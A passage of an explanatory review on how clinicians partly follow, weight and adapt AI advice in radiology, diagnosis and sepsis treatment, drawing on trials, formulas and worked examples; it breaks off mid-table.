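The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more common its prediction is among patients with the abnormality than among those without it. Someone who combines the evidence correctly gives a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (b) and her own information (d). If a person's b is smaller than her d, she gives the AI too little weight compared with her own information, which the researchers call automation neglect.

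Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 60% chance of an abnormality, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and the AI's prediction is four times as common among patients with the abnormality as among those without it. If the two sources were independent, the correct odds would be 1.5 × 4 = 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. A radiologist who gives the AI half weight multiplies her odds by the square root of four, or 2, and arrives at 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

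But the radiologist and the AI have looked at the same X-ray, and the same shadow may have influenced both. Among patients whose X-rays look like this to her, the AI's prediction might be only 1.5 times as common in those with the abnormality as in those without it. The correct odds are then 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 69%. Because she ignored the overlap, she moved too far towards the AI's prediction, even though she gave it only half weight.

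In the model that best fitted the data, radiologists gave the AI's advice too little weight and counted the evidence they shared with it twice. Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting alone could not make the AI's help harmful, because the radiologist would still gain something from the new information, but double counting can leave her worse off than without the AI. They calculate that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without it.

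A partial change in a radiologist's probability estimate can leave her recommendation unchanged or reverse it. Suppose she recommends follow-up whenever the probability is above 30%. If the AI's advice raises her estimate from 60% to 75%, her recommendation stays the same. If it raises her estimate from 25% to 35%, she now recommends follow-up. A researcher who recorded only the yes-or-no recommendation would miss the first change and could mistake the second for complete acceptance of the AI's view.

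In a talk summarised in the conference report *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, described a follow-up study that found substantial differences between clinicians. The AI may therefore have improved some radiologists' performance and worsened that of others, even with an average effect near zero.

### Language models: choosing from a longer list

A language model can write a whole assessment, with many parts that a physician could keep, change or delete. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 that they had instructed to work with physicians on diagnosis. They analysed the answers of 70 US physicians (39 residents and 31 attendings) to up to six written cases based on real patients.

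The physicians had to give three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps for investigating the case. The AI offered five diagnoses and seven next steps, so the physicians had to leave some of its suggestions out. Leaving one out did not necessarily mean that the physician disagreed with it.

One group of physicians saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, gave the AI their answers along with the case, and then revised or kept them. The AI also compared its analysis with the physician's and commented on each diagnosis, and physicians could question it. One physician pointed out that the AI had described a patient as having a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold, and the AI's reply acknowledged the error. A physician can correct a fact like this without rejecting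 the rest of the assessment.

Physicians who saw the AI's advice first scored 85% on average. Those who answered on their own first averaged 75%, which served as the baseline without AI, and then 82% after seeing the advice. Some of their improvement could have come from taking another look at the case. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the physicians who used it.

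Everett and colleagues also gave the final diagnosis and next steps a separate score from 0 to 4. After physicians in the second group saw the AI's analysis, this score rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. (These add up to 147, although the group completed 146 cases.) In the cases where the score fell, physicians replaced a better answer with a worse one.

These changes measure the quality of physicians' answers and do not show which suggestions they adopted. A physician could replace one reasonable test with another and keep the same score. Her score could also rise because she accepted the AI's diagnosis, or because its criticism led her to a different one. The trial shows that physicians revised their answers, but not how often they followed one part of the AI's assessment and rejected another.

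To measure partial reliance, researchers would need to list the diagnoses, tests and treatments in the AI's draft and check what the physician did with each. Counting edited words would not be enough, because a physician may rewrite every sentence in her own style without changing the plan, or change a dose from 5 to 50 milligrams by typing one character. Everett and colleagues' graders assessed the content of the answers, so their scoring at least does not count a change of wording as a clinical disagreement.

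An earlier trial with the same cases found that ordinary GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' scores. Everett and colleagues credit the better result in their trial to its collaborative design. That is plausible, but the two trials also had different participants. Only 8% of those in the new trial had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier one. The new trial ended in January 2025, so it does not show how physicians would use more recent models.

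### What varies between these decisions

The studies differ in what a clinician can accept separately, in whether researchers have an answer to check against and in whether the clinician decides before seeing the advice:

| Decision | What a clinician can accept separately | Reference answer | Clinician decides first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis treatment | Each drug, its dose and its timing | Usually none | In some studies |
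| Radiotherapy dose | Nothing, but she can move partway | None | Yes |
| Nodules on a lung scan | Each mark | Possible in principle, but not used in the field study | Yes |
| Abnormalities on a chest X-ray | Each abnormality, and she can move partway on its probability | Opinion of five specialists | In part of the experiment |
| Diagnosis with a language model | Each diagnosis and next step | Graders' judgment | In one of two groups |

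Whether one spot on a lung scan is a nodule usually has little bearing on whether another is, so a study of lung scans can reasonably count the AI marks that readers accept. In sepsis, the parts of a treatment plan depend on one another, so the same kind of count could give a sensible plan and a dangerous combination the same score.

The chest X-ray experiment had a reference answer, so it could show that radiologists' adjustments did not make them more accurate on average. In the radiotherapy study, clinicians also moved towards the AI's advice, but nobody could tell whether they should have moved further or not at all.

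Deciding before seeing the AI's advice does not determine how clinicians use it. Radiologists in all three hospital departments decided first, but only those in the lung department regularly used the AI's results. Everett and colleagues' trial provides better evidence about the effect of order because it randomly assigned physicians to see the AI's advice before or after making their own assessment. Overall scores did not differ significantly between the two groups, but physicians who saw the AI first scored about nine percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1 to 16 points).

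According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, a meta-analysis of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues had a similar result. Results were better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician and the AI worked in sequence, with one handing the case to the other. This is only indirect evidence about the order used in Everett and colleagues' trial, because handing over a case is not quite the same as deciding first and then revising.

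Deciding before consulting a language model can also change the model's advice. Everett and colleagues examined 29 cases in which the physician answered first and 29 in which the AI did. The AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of the first group but only 3% of the second. The physician's answers seem to have influenced the AI even though the researchers had told it to disregard them when making its own analysis.

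If the AI sees a physician's first answer before giving advice, she may be agreeing with her own ideas when she agrees with the AI. Her first answer is also no longer an independent baseline, because it helped shape the advice that researchers want to compare it with. Researchers can avoid this by recording her answer but withholding it from the AI until the AI has finished its own analysis.

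## When is following part of a recommendation better than following all or none?

Following part of a recommendation makes most sense when a clinician has information the AI lacks about one component, and can change that component without making the rest of the plan worse. For a single number, such as a dose, a compromise between the clinician's figure and the AI's is often more accurate than either. A compromise between two treatment plans is not generally better than either plan, and can be worse than both.

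### The argument for negotiation

Sivaraman and colleagues consider negotiation the closest of their four patterns to appropriate reliance. They start from the premise that many treatment decisions have no evident right answer. In such cases, the AI should improve decisions on average, but clinicians get no immediate feedback on whether a particular recommendation was appropriate. This is true of sepsis, but it does not by itself justify following only part of the advice. A doctor who cannot tell which of two plans is better has no reason to expect a mixture to do better than following either plan in full or choosing one at random.

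They add that negotiators saw a range of plausible next steps for each patient, whereas other participants saw only the action that followed from their own assessment. A clinician who is considering several options is more likely to notice when the AI suggests a good one. But there may be no sensible compromise between two treatments. For example, either of two antibiotics might cure an infection at full dose when half a dose of each would not.

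The argument depends mostly on their remaining premise, that negotiators could override a component when they had a specific reason to in that patient's case. For example, a doctor who sees that a patient already has too much fluid can refuse more and still follow the vasopressor advice. This justifies overriding a component for a reason, but not habitually splitting the difference between the AI's recommendation and the doctor's own plan.

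Sivaraman and colleagues concede that negotiators had to decide for themselves which components to rely on, which may have made their decisions less consistent. Inconsistency does not harm patients on average if the options are equally good, but if one is better, some patients will get the worse one because of who is on duty.

### Combining two estimates of one dose

A statistical argument also supports partial reliance when the decision comes down to one number. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) describes an estimate as the sum of the truth, a constant bias and a random error. Averaging two estimates reduces the random error because the errors sometimes cancel.

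Suppose the best fluid dose for a patient is 400 millilitres, the doctor plans 500 and the AI recommends 250. Their errors are 100 and 150 millilitres, but the midpoint, 375, is off by just 25. The two estimates fall on either side of the truth, which Larrick and Soll (2006) call "bracketing" in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*. If the best dose were 600, both estimates would be too low, with errors of 100 and 350, and the midpoint would be off by 225, the average of the two errors. The midpoint's error is never larger than that average, and it is smaller whenever the estimates bracket the truth. Larrick and Soll's experiments showed that people often misunderstand this, although less so when the bracketing was easier to see.

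The midpoint is best only if both estimates are equally accurate. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive the best weight when they are not. They assume that both sets of errors are independent, normally distributed and unbiased, meaning that they average out to zero. If C is the standard deviation of the clinician's errors and A that of the AI's, then

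Weight on the AI = C² / (C² + A²)

The AI's weight is the clinician's error variance (the squared standard deviation) divided by the sum of the clinician's and the AI's error variances. The AI should therefore get more weight when the clinician is less accurate.

Take a standard deviation of 200 millilitres for the clinician and 100 for the AI. The AI's weight is 40,000 / (40,000 + 10,000) = 0.8. If the doctor plans 500 millilitres and the AI recommends 250, she should give 300. Over many patients, the standard deviation of her final doses around the best dose would be about 89 millilitres, which is better than either the doctor or the AI alone. Other weights give larger errors:

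| Weight on the AI | What the doctor does | Standard deviation of the error (mL) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the AI | 200 |
| 0.27 | Moves about a quarter of the way | 148 |
| 0.5 | Splits the difference | 112 |
| 0.8 | Uses the best weight | 89 |
| 1 | Adopts the AI's dose | 100 |

In this example, a compromise between the doctor's dose and the AI's is better than the AI's dose only if it gives the AI's dose a weight between 0.6 and 1. A doctor who would move less than 60% of the way toward the AI's dose would do better to adopt it outright.

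People usually move much less than that, even towards good advice. The 0.27 in the table is the average weight of advice in an experiment by Yaniv, who asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events. He then showed them another student's estimate for each event and let them revise their own, with a bonus for accuracy. Roughly equal weights would have been sensible because the advisers were fellow students, but 28 of the 30 gave the advice less than half weight on average. The advice still made them more accurate, though less than it could have. Students who knew more discounted it more. In Yaniv's further experiments, people gave less weight to advice that was far from their own estimate. This can be wise, since distant advice may be wrong, but the person's own estimate may be wrong instead.

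Yaniv suggests that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* tested this explanation and another, that people think too highly of themselves, and found that neither adequately explained the results. Participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining two other people's estimates, even though they received the same feedback on accuracy. A doctor who moves her estimate a quarter of the way towards an accurate AI's is under-relying on it, though she may feel that she has weighed its advice fairly.

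The formula also requires her to know how accurate she and the AI are. Bednarik and Schultze worked out what happens when she misjudges this. In the fluid example, the AI's error variance is a quarter of hers. If she overrates her accuracy threefold, she will believe the AI's variance is three-quarters of hers and give its estimate a weight of 0.57. The standard deviation of her errors is then 103 millilitres, slightly more than if she had adopted the AI's dose. But a compromise limits the damage if she misjudges which of them is more accurate, as she would if she overrated herself fivefold. Weighting the estimates by that belief gives an error of 120 millilitres. If she could only accept or reject the advice, she would reject it, and her error would be 200 millilitres.

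For sepsis, nobody can put real numbers into the formula, because measuring the errors would require knowing the best doses. The formula can still show which facts would justify moving further towards the AI's recommendation.

### When the clinician and the AI make the same mistakes

A compromise between a clinician's and an AI's recommendations cancels random errors best when those errors are independent. But the two often use the same patient record, and the AI Clinician was trained on doctors' past decisions. If a faulty measurement makes a patient's blood pressure look lower than it is, both may recommend too much treatment, and any compromise between them will still be too much.

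If the errors have a correlation of r, the best weight becomes

Weight on the AI = (C² − rCA) / (C² + A² − 2rCA)

which reduces to the earlier formula when r is zero. In the fluid example, a correlation of 0.25 raises the AI's best weight to 0.875, and the combined error is 97 millilitres, barely below the AI's own 100. At a correlation of 0.5 the best weight is 1. The doctor's estimate then adds nothing, and she should adopt the AI's dose. If she were the more accurate one, the same overlap would make the AI's estimate useless to her.

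An AI's accuracy therefore matters less than how much its information adds to what the person already knows. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) treats this added value as one of the two main forces in its model of when AI advice helps. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists double-counted the evidence that they and the AI had in common, which illustrates the danger of ignoring the overlap.

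A shared bias is harder to remove than shared random errors. If the doctor's and the AI's doses are both 100 millilitres too low on average, any weighted average of them will be as well. A bias in the AI alone is easier to correct if the doctor knows about it. Several clinicians in the 2023 study thought the AI's fluid doses were far too small. If a doctor knew that the doses were 150 millilitres too low on average, she should add 150 millilitres before combining them with her own. Giving the AI less weight instead would leave some of the bias in place and discard useful information.

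Bednarik and Schultze describe an earlier model by Soll and Larrick in which averaging two people's estimates is usually better than choosing one, but choosing is better if one person is much more accurate and it is easy to tell who. A shared bias increases the advantage of choosing.

It may also be better to divide cases between people and the AI. In a fact-checking study by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), the best policy automated the cases in which the AI was confident and left the uncertain ones to people, who could see the AI's prediction. Having people use the AI's predictions added almost nothing beyond this selective automation. This is evidence that, for a single judgment, deciding case by case whether to rely on the AI works better than compromising between its judgment and a person's. But a verdict on whether a statement is true has no separate components, so the study does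 not rule out a benefit from overriding one component of a treatment plan.

### When a mixture is worse than either plan

The weighting formula assumes one best dose, with estimates scattered around it. A treatment plan may have two good versions with worse ones between them. Suppose the AI recommends a small amount of fluid and an immediate vasopressor, while the doctor would give a large amount of fluid and no vasopressor. The invented figures below are the patient's chances of survival:

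| | Vasopressor now (AI) | No vasopressor (doctor) |
|---|---|---|
| Small amount of fluid (AI) | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Large amount of fluid (doctor) | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The doctor would do better to follow the whole recommendation or none of it, because her plan and the AI's each have one main way of raising the patient's blood pressure. If she accepts the AI's advice on fluid but refuses the vasopressor, his blood pressure stays low and his chance of survival falls to 0.70. If she gives her own amount of fluid and adds the vasopressor, she overtreats him and his chance of survival is 0.74.

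Judging the components separately would not help her. Starting the vasopressor looks better than withholding it when averaged over the two amounts of fluid (0.77 versus 0.74). The large amount of fluid looks slightly better than the small one when averaged over the two vasopressor decisions (0.76 versus 0.75). If she chose the option with the higher average for each component, she would give both treatments and end up with 0.74, which is worse than either original plan.

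The components interact: the vasopressor raises survival by 0.10 with a small amount of fluid but lowers it by 0.04 with a large amount. When components don't interact, a mixture can win. Suppose another AI recommends an antibiotic and a fluid dose, and each has the same effect whatever the other is:

| | AI's antibiotic | Doctor's antibiotic |
|---|---|---|
| AI's fluid dose | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Doctor's fluid dose | 0.82 | 0.78 |

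The AI's plan is again worth 0.80 and the doctor's 0.78. But the AI's antibiotic is better by 0.04 and the doctor's fluid dose is better by 0.02, so combining the two gives 0.82. Whenever the components are separable and each party is better at one of them, combining the better components beats both original plans.

The wrong mixture, at 0.76, is the worst of the four. A doctor who picked one of the two mixtures at random would average 0.79, less than if she had followed the AI completely, so to benefit from mixing she needs some idea of which component the AI got right.

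Fluid and vasopressors are harder to separate than this, because both raise blood pressure. The doctor in the opening example partly avoids the problem by testing first, which leaves open the option of a vasopressor.

### When the advice depends on what happens next

The AI Clinician's estimates account for interactions between the two doses within each four-hour period, because the model assigns a value to each pair of doses. While building their interface, Sivaraman and colleagues noticed that the model often gave several pairs similar values, with none clearly the best. If those values are accurate, a doctor could often change one of the doses without making the patient's expected outcome much worse.

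But the term V(s′) in the formula for Q means that each value also assumes the AI's rules will guide treatment after the four hours. Starting a vasopressor now might score well because the AI would reduce it in the next period. If the doctor tends to continue vasopressors for longer, her patient will receive a course of treatment that the estimate does not cover, even if she follows the current recommendation exactly.

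Postponing a component causes a similar problem. Suppose the AI recommends fluid and a vasopressor for this period, but the doctor gives only the fluid and leaves the vasopressor until the next period. By then the patient's state may have changed, and the AI might recommend a different dose or no vasopressor. The value it assigned to starting both together no longer applies.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, show how much damage this can do. They represent adherence by a number, θ, which is the probability that the clinician follows the recommendation at each decision. Otherwise, she does what she would usually do:

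Actual policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × usual policy

In one of their examples, usual practice avoids a new treatment and earns one point in every later period. The AI recommends the new treatment, which earns an extra 0.1 points at first and then also one point per period, provided that the clinician follows the AI's next recommendation too. If she starts the treatment but then reverts to her usual practice, the patient loses one point in every later period. With each period worth half as much as the one before, the total scores are:

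| How often the clinician follows the AI | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.50 |
| 50% of the time | 0.28 |
| 90% of the time | 0.46 |
| 95% of the time | 0.50 |
| Always | 0.55 |

A clinician who follows the advice nine times out of ten does worse than one who never follows it. If she never uses the new treatment, her usual practice does no harm because the situation she handles badly never arises. Following the AI's advice leads to that situation, and the estimated benefit depends on her also following the advice on how to get out of it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the loss compared with usual practice can be arbitrarily large at any level of partial adherence.

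The same example favours partial adherence if the rewards are changed so that the clinician's usual way of continuing the new treatment is better than the AI's. Following the AI half the time then scores 0.78, because she needs the AI's advice to start the treatment and her own habits to manage it well. Partial adherence can beat both policies here only because neither is optimal for the problem as modelled.

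Grand-Clément and Pauphilet propose an "adherence-aware" algorithm that calculates recommendations for the level of adherence developers expect. It looks for the advice that leads to the best results when clinicians follow only some of it. In the example with the harmful new treatment, if clinicians follow the AI less than 95% of the time, recommending usual practice leads to better results than recommending the new treatment. When adherence is close enough to complete, the best advice is the same as for a clinician who always complies.

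Advice that accounts for how often clinicians follow it is never worse on average than usual practice, provided the model of the patient and the estimate of adherence are both correct. Advice that assumes full adherence has no such guarantee. In a simplified simulation with five levels of illness and three drug doses, ignoring adherence lost up to 6.5% of the achievable score, depending on usual practice and how often the clinician complied. The score combined survival with avoiding aggressive treatment, so this is not a 6.5% difference in mortality.

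Developers may not know in advance how often a person will follow an algorithm's advice. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (2023) describes an algorithm that learns this over time and adjusts its recommendations to match.

These models do not fully capture negotiation. In the basic version, the clinician takes either the recommended action or her usual one, so she can't combine the AI's fluid dose with her own vasopressor dose. The model also leaves out her reasons for departing from the advice. A clinician who departs at random may do badly, but one who departs mainly when the AI is wrong could do much better than the model predicts. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet acknowledge that richer models, in which the human and the algorithm each have only part of the information, could show other ways the two complement each other.

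### What the clinician knows and the AI doesn't

Clinicians in the 2023 study considered bedside tests, such as an ultrasound or raising the patient's legs, more reliable than any of the data the AI used. Researchers use the term "private information" for information that is available to a person but not to an algorithm. It is the best reason to override part of a recommendation, but a clinician who has it for one patient may not have it for the next.

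Overriding a tool's recommendations can help in some cases but do harm when people do it too often. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment at a car-parts retailer in which merchants overrode a tool's recommendations 71% of the time, reducing profitability by 5.8%. But their overrides increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing, for which the tool had little past data.

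A natural mistake is to give the AI's advice the same weight in every case. Balakrishnan and colleagues, in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call this "naïve advice weighting". They asked people online to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to average their predictions with the algorithm's, giving it the same weight whether or not they had valuable private information. This increased their prediction errors by 20% to 61%.

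Giving AI advice the same weight in every case leads to both under-reliance and over-reliance. Suppose an AI recommends 500 millilitres of fluid for each of two patients. The doctor has no extra information about the first and would have guessed 300. An ultrasound shows her that the second is overloaded and should have none. If the AI is right about the first patient, the best doses are 500 and 0. Giving the AI half weight both times produces 400 and 250, which is too little for the first patient and far too much for the second, even though her average weight may look reasonable.

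For some patients, no weighted average of the AI's dose and the doctor's would be right. Suppose the AI recommends 750 millilitres of fluid based on a record that omits a 300-millilitre fluid loss. The doctor, who knows about the loss, plans to give 900 millilitres instead of the 600 she would have given without it. If the AI's dose is right apart from the missing loss, the patient needs 750 + 300 = 1,050 millilitres, which is more than any compromise between 750 and 900. The doctor should accept the AI's analysis of the recorded data and add 300 millilitres for the missing loss. Her final dose is then further from the AI's than her own plan was, even though she has made better use of the AI.

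*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* recommends asking people for this kind of correction. People say how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast to allow for information it doesn't use, rather than making a complete forecast themselves. A complete forecast contains random errors about everything, including matters the algorithm already handles well. The paper proves, in simplified models, that asking only for the correction leads to more accurate predictions when people make random errors.

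Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people can learn to avoid constant weighting. When participants could see which information the algorithm used, their errors fell by 25%. Errors fell by 34% when the researchers steered participants away from averaging and towards departing from the algorithm only because of information it lacked. The participants were predicting sales, and the researchers could check their predictions, so we can't assume improvements of that size in intensive care.

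Another way to vary the weight is to give more to whichever party is more confident in a particular case. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024), combining people's judgments with those of one or more machines in this way consistently improved performance at classifying images and forecasting the results of neuroscience experiments. This approach depends on confidence being a good guide to accuracy, which researchers can check for images but not for most sepsis treatments.

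Negotiators in the 2023 study may have been closer to constant weighting than their selective behaviour suggests. Sivaraman and colleagues report that these clinicians tended to have a fixed level of trust or scepticism towards the AI, which rarely depended on the type of patient. This seems to conflict with the 12 decisions in which they took the severity of illness into account. Severity may have affected how much risk they would accept without changing how reliable they thought the AI was.

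Private information about one component can also affect the others. If raising a patient's legs shows that more fluid would not help him, the doctor has a good reason to withhold the fluid the AI recommended. But the AI chose its vasopressor dose to go with that fluid, so she should also reconsider the dose.

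## Do clinicians who adapt AI advice make better decisions?

In an experiment with 228 critical care physicians, those who saw a single AI recommendation chose a top-rated sepsis treatment in 56% of decisions, compared with 47% when physicians had no AI. If they had followed every recommendation, they would have done so in only 32%. The physicians clearly did better than the AI, but the evidence that the AI helped them is weaker, because the nine-point gain could be due to chance. In other experiments, clinicians who were free to accept or reject an AI's advice often accepted bad advice and sometimes rejected good advice.

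Sivaraman and colleagues report the sepsis experiment in their October 2026 preprint. Their 2023 study showed that clinicians negotiated with the AI, but it could not show whether negotiating led to better plans. In the new experiment, an expert panel rated every plan a physician could choose.

### A model that did worse in complex cases

The AI, the same model used in the 2026 think-aloud study, compared each patient with 100 similar past patients. It recommended whichever of 12 possible plans for the next four hours had the lowest death rate among the similar patients who had received that plan.

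The researchers first used weighted importance sampling to estimate the model's value from the records of 6,928 patients held out of its training. They scored survival as +15 and death as −15, with small adjustments as a patient's organ function improved or worsened. By this estimate, the AI's plans scored 2.97 points higher than the treating clinicians' plans. Survival and death are 30 points apart, so this roughly equals preventing ten deaths per 100 patients, ignoring the small adjustments and the discount for time. An effect that large is hard to believe because the model agreed with the clinicians on 90.5% of vasopressor decisions and 67.6% of fluid decisions. The earlier doubts about this kind of estimate also apply here.

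Sivaraman and colleagues then repeated the estimate for four groups of patients, each meeting a different definition of a complex case for at least a fifth of their time in the records:

| Patients | Share of all patients | AI's value minus clinicians' (95% confidence interval) | Difference from the remaining patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 2.97 (1.22 to 4.61) | |
| Severe organ dysfunction | 26% | 2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) | −0.14 (p = 0.94) |
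| Abnormal results in at least five body systems | 21% | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) | −6.00 (p = 0.026) |
| Plausible plans that differed widely | 40% | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) | −4.83 (p = 0.026) |
| At least four plausible plans | 16% | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) | −4.78 (p = 0.09) |

The AI's advantage disappeared under three of the four definitions, and the drop was statistically significant for two of them. All three intervals include zero, so the negative values don't show that the AI was worse than the clinicians. Severe illness alone made little difference. The model did worse when the signs conflicted or several treatments were plausible, which are the cases where clinicians had said they most wanted help.

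How the model chooses a plan may be part of the problem. Suppose four plans each went to 25 of the 100 similar patients, and the true risk of death was 30% with all four. By chance alone, the plan with the fewest deaths would show a death rate of about 21% on average. The model would recommend it as the safest, even though it was no safer than the others. More data would reduce this error. But Sivaraman and colleagues doubt that larger datasets or better models would necessarily help in complex cases, because the usual clinical measurements leave so much uncertainty about who will die.

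### Six patients and three kinds of advice

The experiment ran online from October to December 2025. The researchers recruited from lists of about 1,700 US physicians, so the 228 in the analysis may have been more interested in AI than their colleagues. Most worked at academic hospitals, and 92% had at least five years' experience in intensive care. They took a median of 106 seconds per decision.

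Each physician assessed four to six cases, which the researchers had chosen from real patient records for their complexity. One was a 63-year-old woman with sepsis from a kidney infection, whose blood pressure was 71/53 after a litre of fluid. Her low blood pressure was a reason to give more fluid, but she was also slightly breathless and had crackles in her lungs, which can be signs that a patient already has too much.

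For each patient, the physicians chose one of 14 to 16 plans. Twelve of these combined a fluid option (a diuretic, no fluid, up to a litre, or more than a litre) with a vasopressor option (none, one, or several). The rest were if-then plans, such as giving less than a litre of fluid and starting a vasopressor if the patient didn't respond. The doctor in the opening example could have recorded her plan exactly, but the AI could never have recommended it because its model included only the 12 fixed combinations.

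The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three advice formats. "Recommended Treatment" showed the plan with the lowest estimated risk of death. "Options to Consider" showed two or three low-risk plans, and "Options to Avoid" showed one to three high-risk plans. They hoped the two "Options" formats would leave physicians more room to reason for themselves and so protect them from bad advice. Each physician also made the decision for one randomly chosen patient without AI.

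Five intensive care specialists had already rated each plan for each patient from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help), without seeing the AI's output. The researchers called a plan optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient. Each patient had between one and four optimal plans.

These ratings are expert opinion. For 28 of the 88 plans, the experts' ratings differed by more than three points, and they settled on a score through discussion. The top rating for a patient was sometimes only 5, so "optimal" could mean the best of several doubtful choices. The measure also gives no partial credit, so if the best plan for a patient scored 7, choosing a plan rated 6 counted the same as choosing one rated 1.

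### What physicians chose with each format

The last column of the table gives the odds ratio for an optimal choice with each AI format, compared with unaided physicians. A ratio above 1 means the odds were higher with the AI format.

| Advice | Optimal choices | If physicians had always followed the advice | Odds ratio compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | | |
| Recommended Treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% | 1.69 (p = 0.077) |
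| Options to Consider | 47.9% | 31.2% | 1.08 (p = 0.98) |
| Options to Avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% | 0.81 (p = 0.74) |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid (p = 0.002), but no format was significantly better than having no AI. The single recommendation came closest. The 95% confidence interval for its odds ratio, 1.10 to 2.58, excludes 1, but the p-value of 0.077 is adjusted for the comparisons among all four conditions, because making more comparisons makes a chance difference more likely.

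The result also depends on the measure of quality. Sivaraman and colleagues planned to analyse the panel's full seven-point ratings but switched to the share of optimal choices because it is easier to interpret. In the originally registered analysis, the odds ratio for the single recommendation compared with no AI was only 1.22 (interval 0.89 to 1.67). Its advantage over options to avoid was still significant, but barely (p = 0.049).

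One further analysis did favour the single recommendation over no AI, with an odds ratio of 2.26 (p = 0.008). It counted the best plan for each patient and any plan rated 6 or 7 as good enough, and it adjusted for the quality of the AI's advice. The adjustment makes the comparison between formats fairer, because some happened to show better advice than others. Without it, the odds ratio was 1.47, and the interval again included 1. A hospital deciding whether to use this AI would care more about the unadjusted figure, since its doctors would receive the advice as it is.

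Most of the gap between 56.3% and 31.8% doesn't require any skill in using AI. A physician who ignored the AI could expect to choose an optimal plan 47.1% of the time, which would account for about 15 of the 24 points. Only the remaining nine could be a benefit of the advice.

The other formats protected physicians from bad advice less than the researchers had hoped. When the AI listed poor options to consider, the share of physicians choosing one of them rose from 1.8% without AI to 17.8% with it. When the AI wrongly listed good plans as ones to avoid, the share choosing those plans fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Some physicians were frustrated to see several conflicting options, and 23 commented that they would rather know what to do than what not to do.

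### Plans next to the AI's plan

To find out how physicians had used the advice, the researchers arranged the plans in a grid, with fluid along one side and vasopressors along the other. They called a plan "Mentioned" if it was on the AI's display. A plan was "Adjacent" if it matched a mentioned plan on one treatment and was one step away on the other. All remaining plans were "Other". If the AI recommended up to a litre of fluid and one vasopressor, the grid would look like this:

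| | Diuretic | No fluid | Up to 1 litre | More than 1 litre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor | Other | Other | Adjacent | Other |
| One vasopressor | Other | Adjacent | Mentioned | Adjacent |
| Several vasopressors | Other | Other | Adjacent | Other |

An adjacent plan always keeps one component of the advice and changes the other slightly, but partial reliance also includes larger changes. For example, a physician who starts the recommended vasopressor but gives a diuretic instead of fluid has followed half of the advice, yet her plan counts as "Other".

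These are the shares of physicians who chose each kind of plan, with and without the single recommendation. The shares for "Other" are 100% minus the first two rows.

| Plan chosen | Without AI | With Recommended Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | 8.0% | 26.8% |
| Adjacent | 33.3% | 33.2% |
| Other | 58.7% | 40.0% |
| Adjacent, when the advice was good | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| Adjacent, when the advice was poor | 25.5% | 38.8% |

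Fewer physicians chose a plan adjacent to the AI's advice when the advice was good (p = 0.003), and more did when it was poor, though that increase was not significant on its own (p = 0.09). The difference between these two changes was highly significant. Overall, the share of adjacent plans did not change.

When the advice was poor, adjacent plans were also much more likely to be optimal than "Other" plans, with odds about 48 times as high (interval 14 to 173). Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that physicians selectively turned weak recommendations into better plans. They call this "advice adaptation".

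Physicians who saw the recommendation for the woman with the kidney infection were 24 percentage points more likely to choose to give fluid and add a vasopressor only if she didn't respond. The AI had moved physicians towards this plan even though it could not propose it. For another patient, on a ventilator with pneumonia and already receiving norepinephrine, the share who added a vasopressor and avoided fluid rose by 18 percentage points.

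### Did adapting the advice cause the improvement?

Each physician made only one choice per patient, so we don't know what they would have chosen without the advice. The researchers inferred adaptation by comparing groups. Among physicians given poor advice, 38.8% chose an adjacent plan, compared with 25.5% of those given no advice. About two-thirds of those who seemed to adapt the advice might therefore have chosen the same plan without it.

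Because the researchers randomised the advice, they can attribute shifts in the group as a whole to it, but they cannot tell which physicians moved or in which direction. A physician who chose an adjacent plan may have started further away and moved towards the AI's plan, or started from the AI's plan and corrected it. Consistent with the second possibility, physicians given the single recommendation were more likely than the others to say in their questionnaires that the AI had given them an initial plan. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, can distinguish the two because they had 50 physicians answer questions about a patient with chest pain, then reconsider after seeing advice from GPT-4.

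The pattern in the table does not prove that physicians could tell good advice from bad. Suppose 40% of physicians take one step towards whatever the AI recommends, without judging it, and that every "Other" plan is two steps away:

| Invented case | Mentioned | Adjacent | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice, before | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| Good advice, after | 25% | 48% | 27% |
| Poor advice, before | 5% | 25% | 70% |
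| Poor advice, after | 15% | 43% | 42% |

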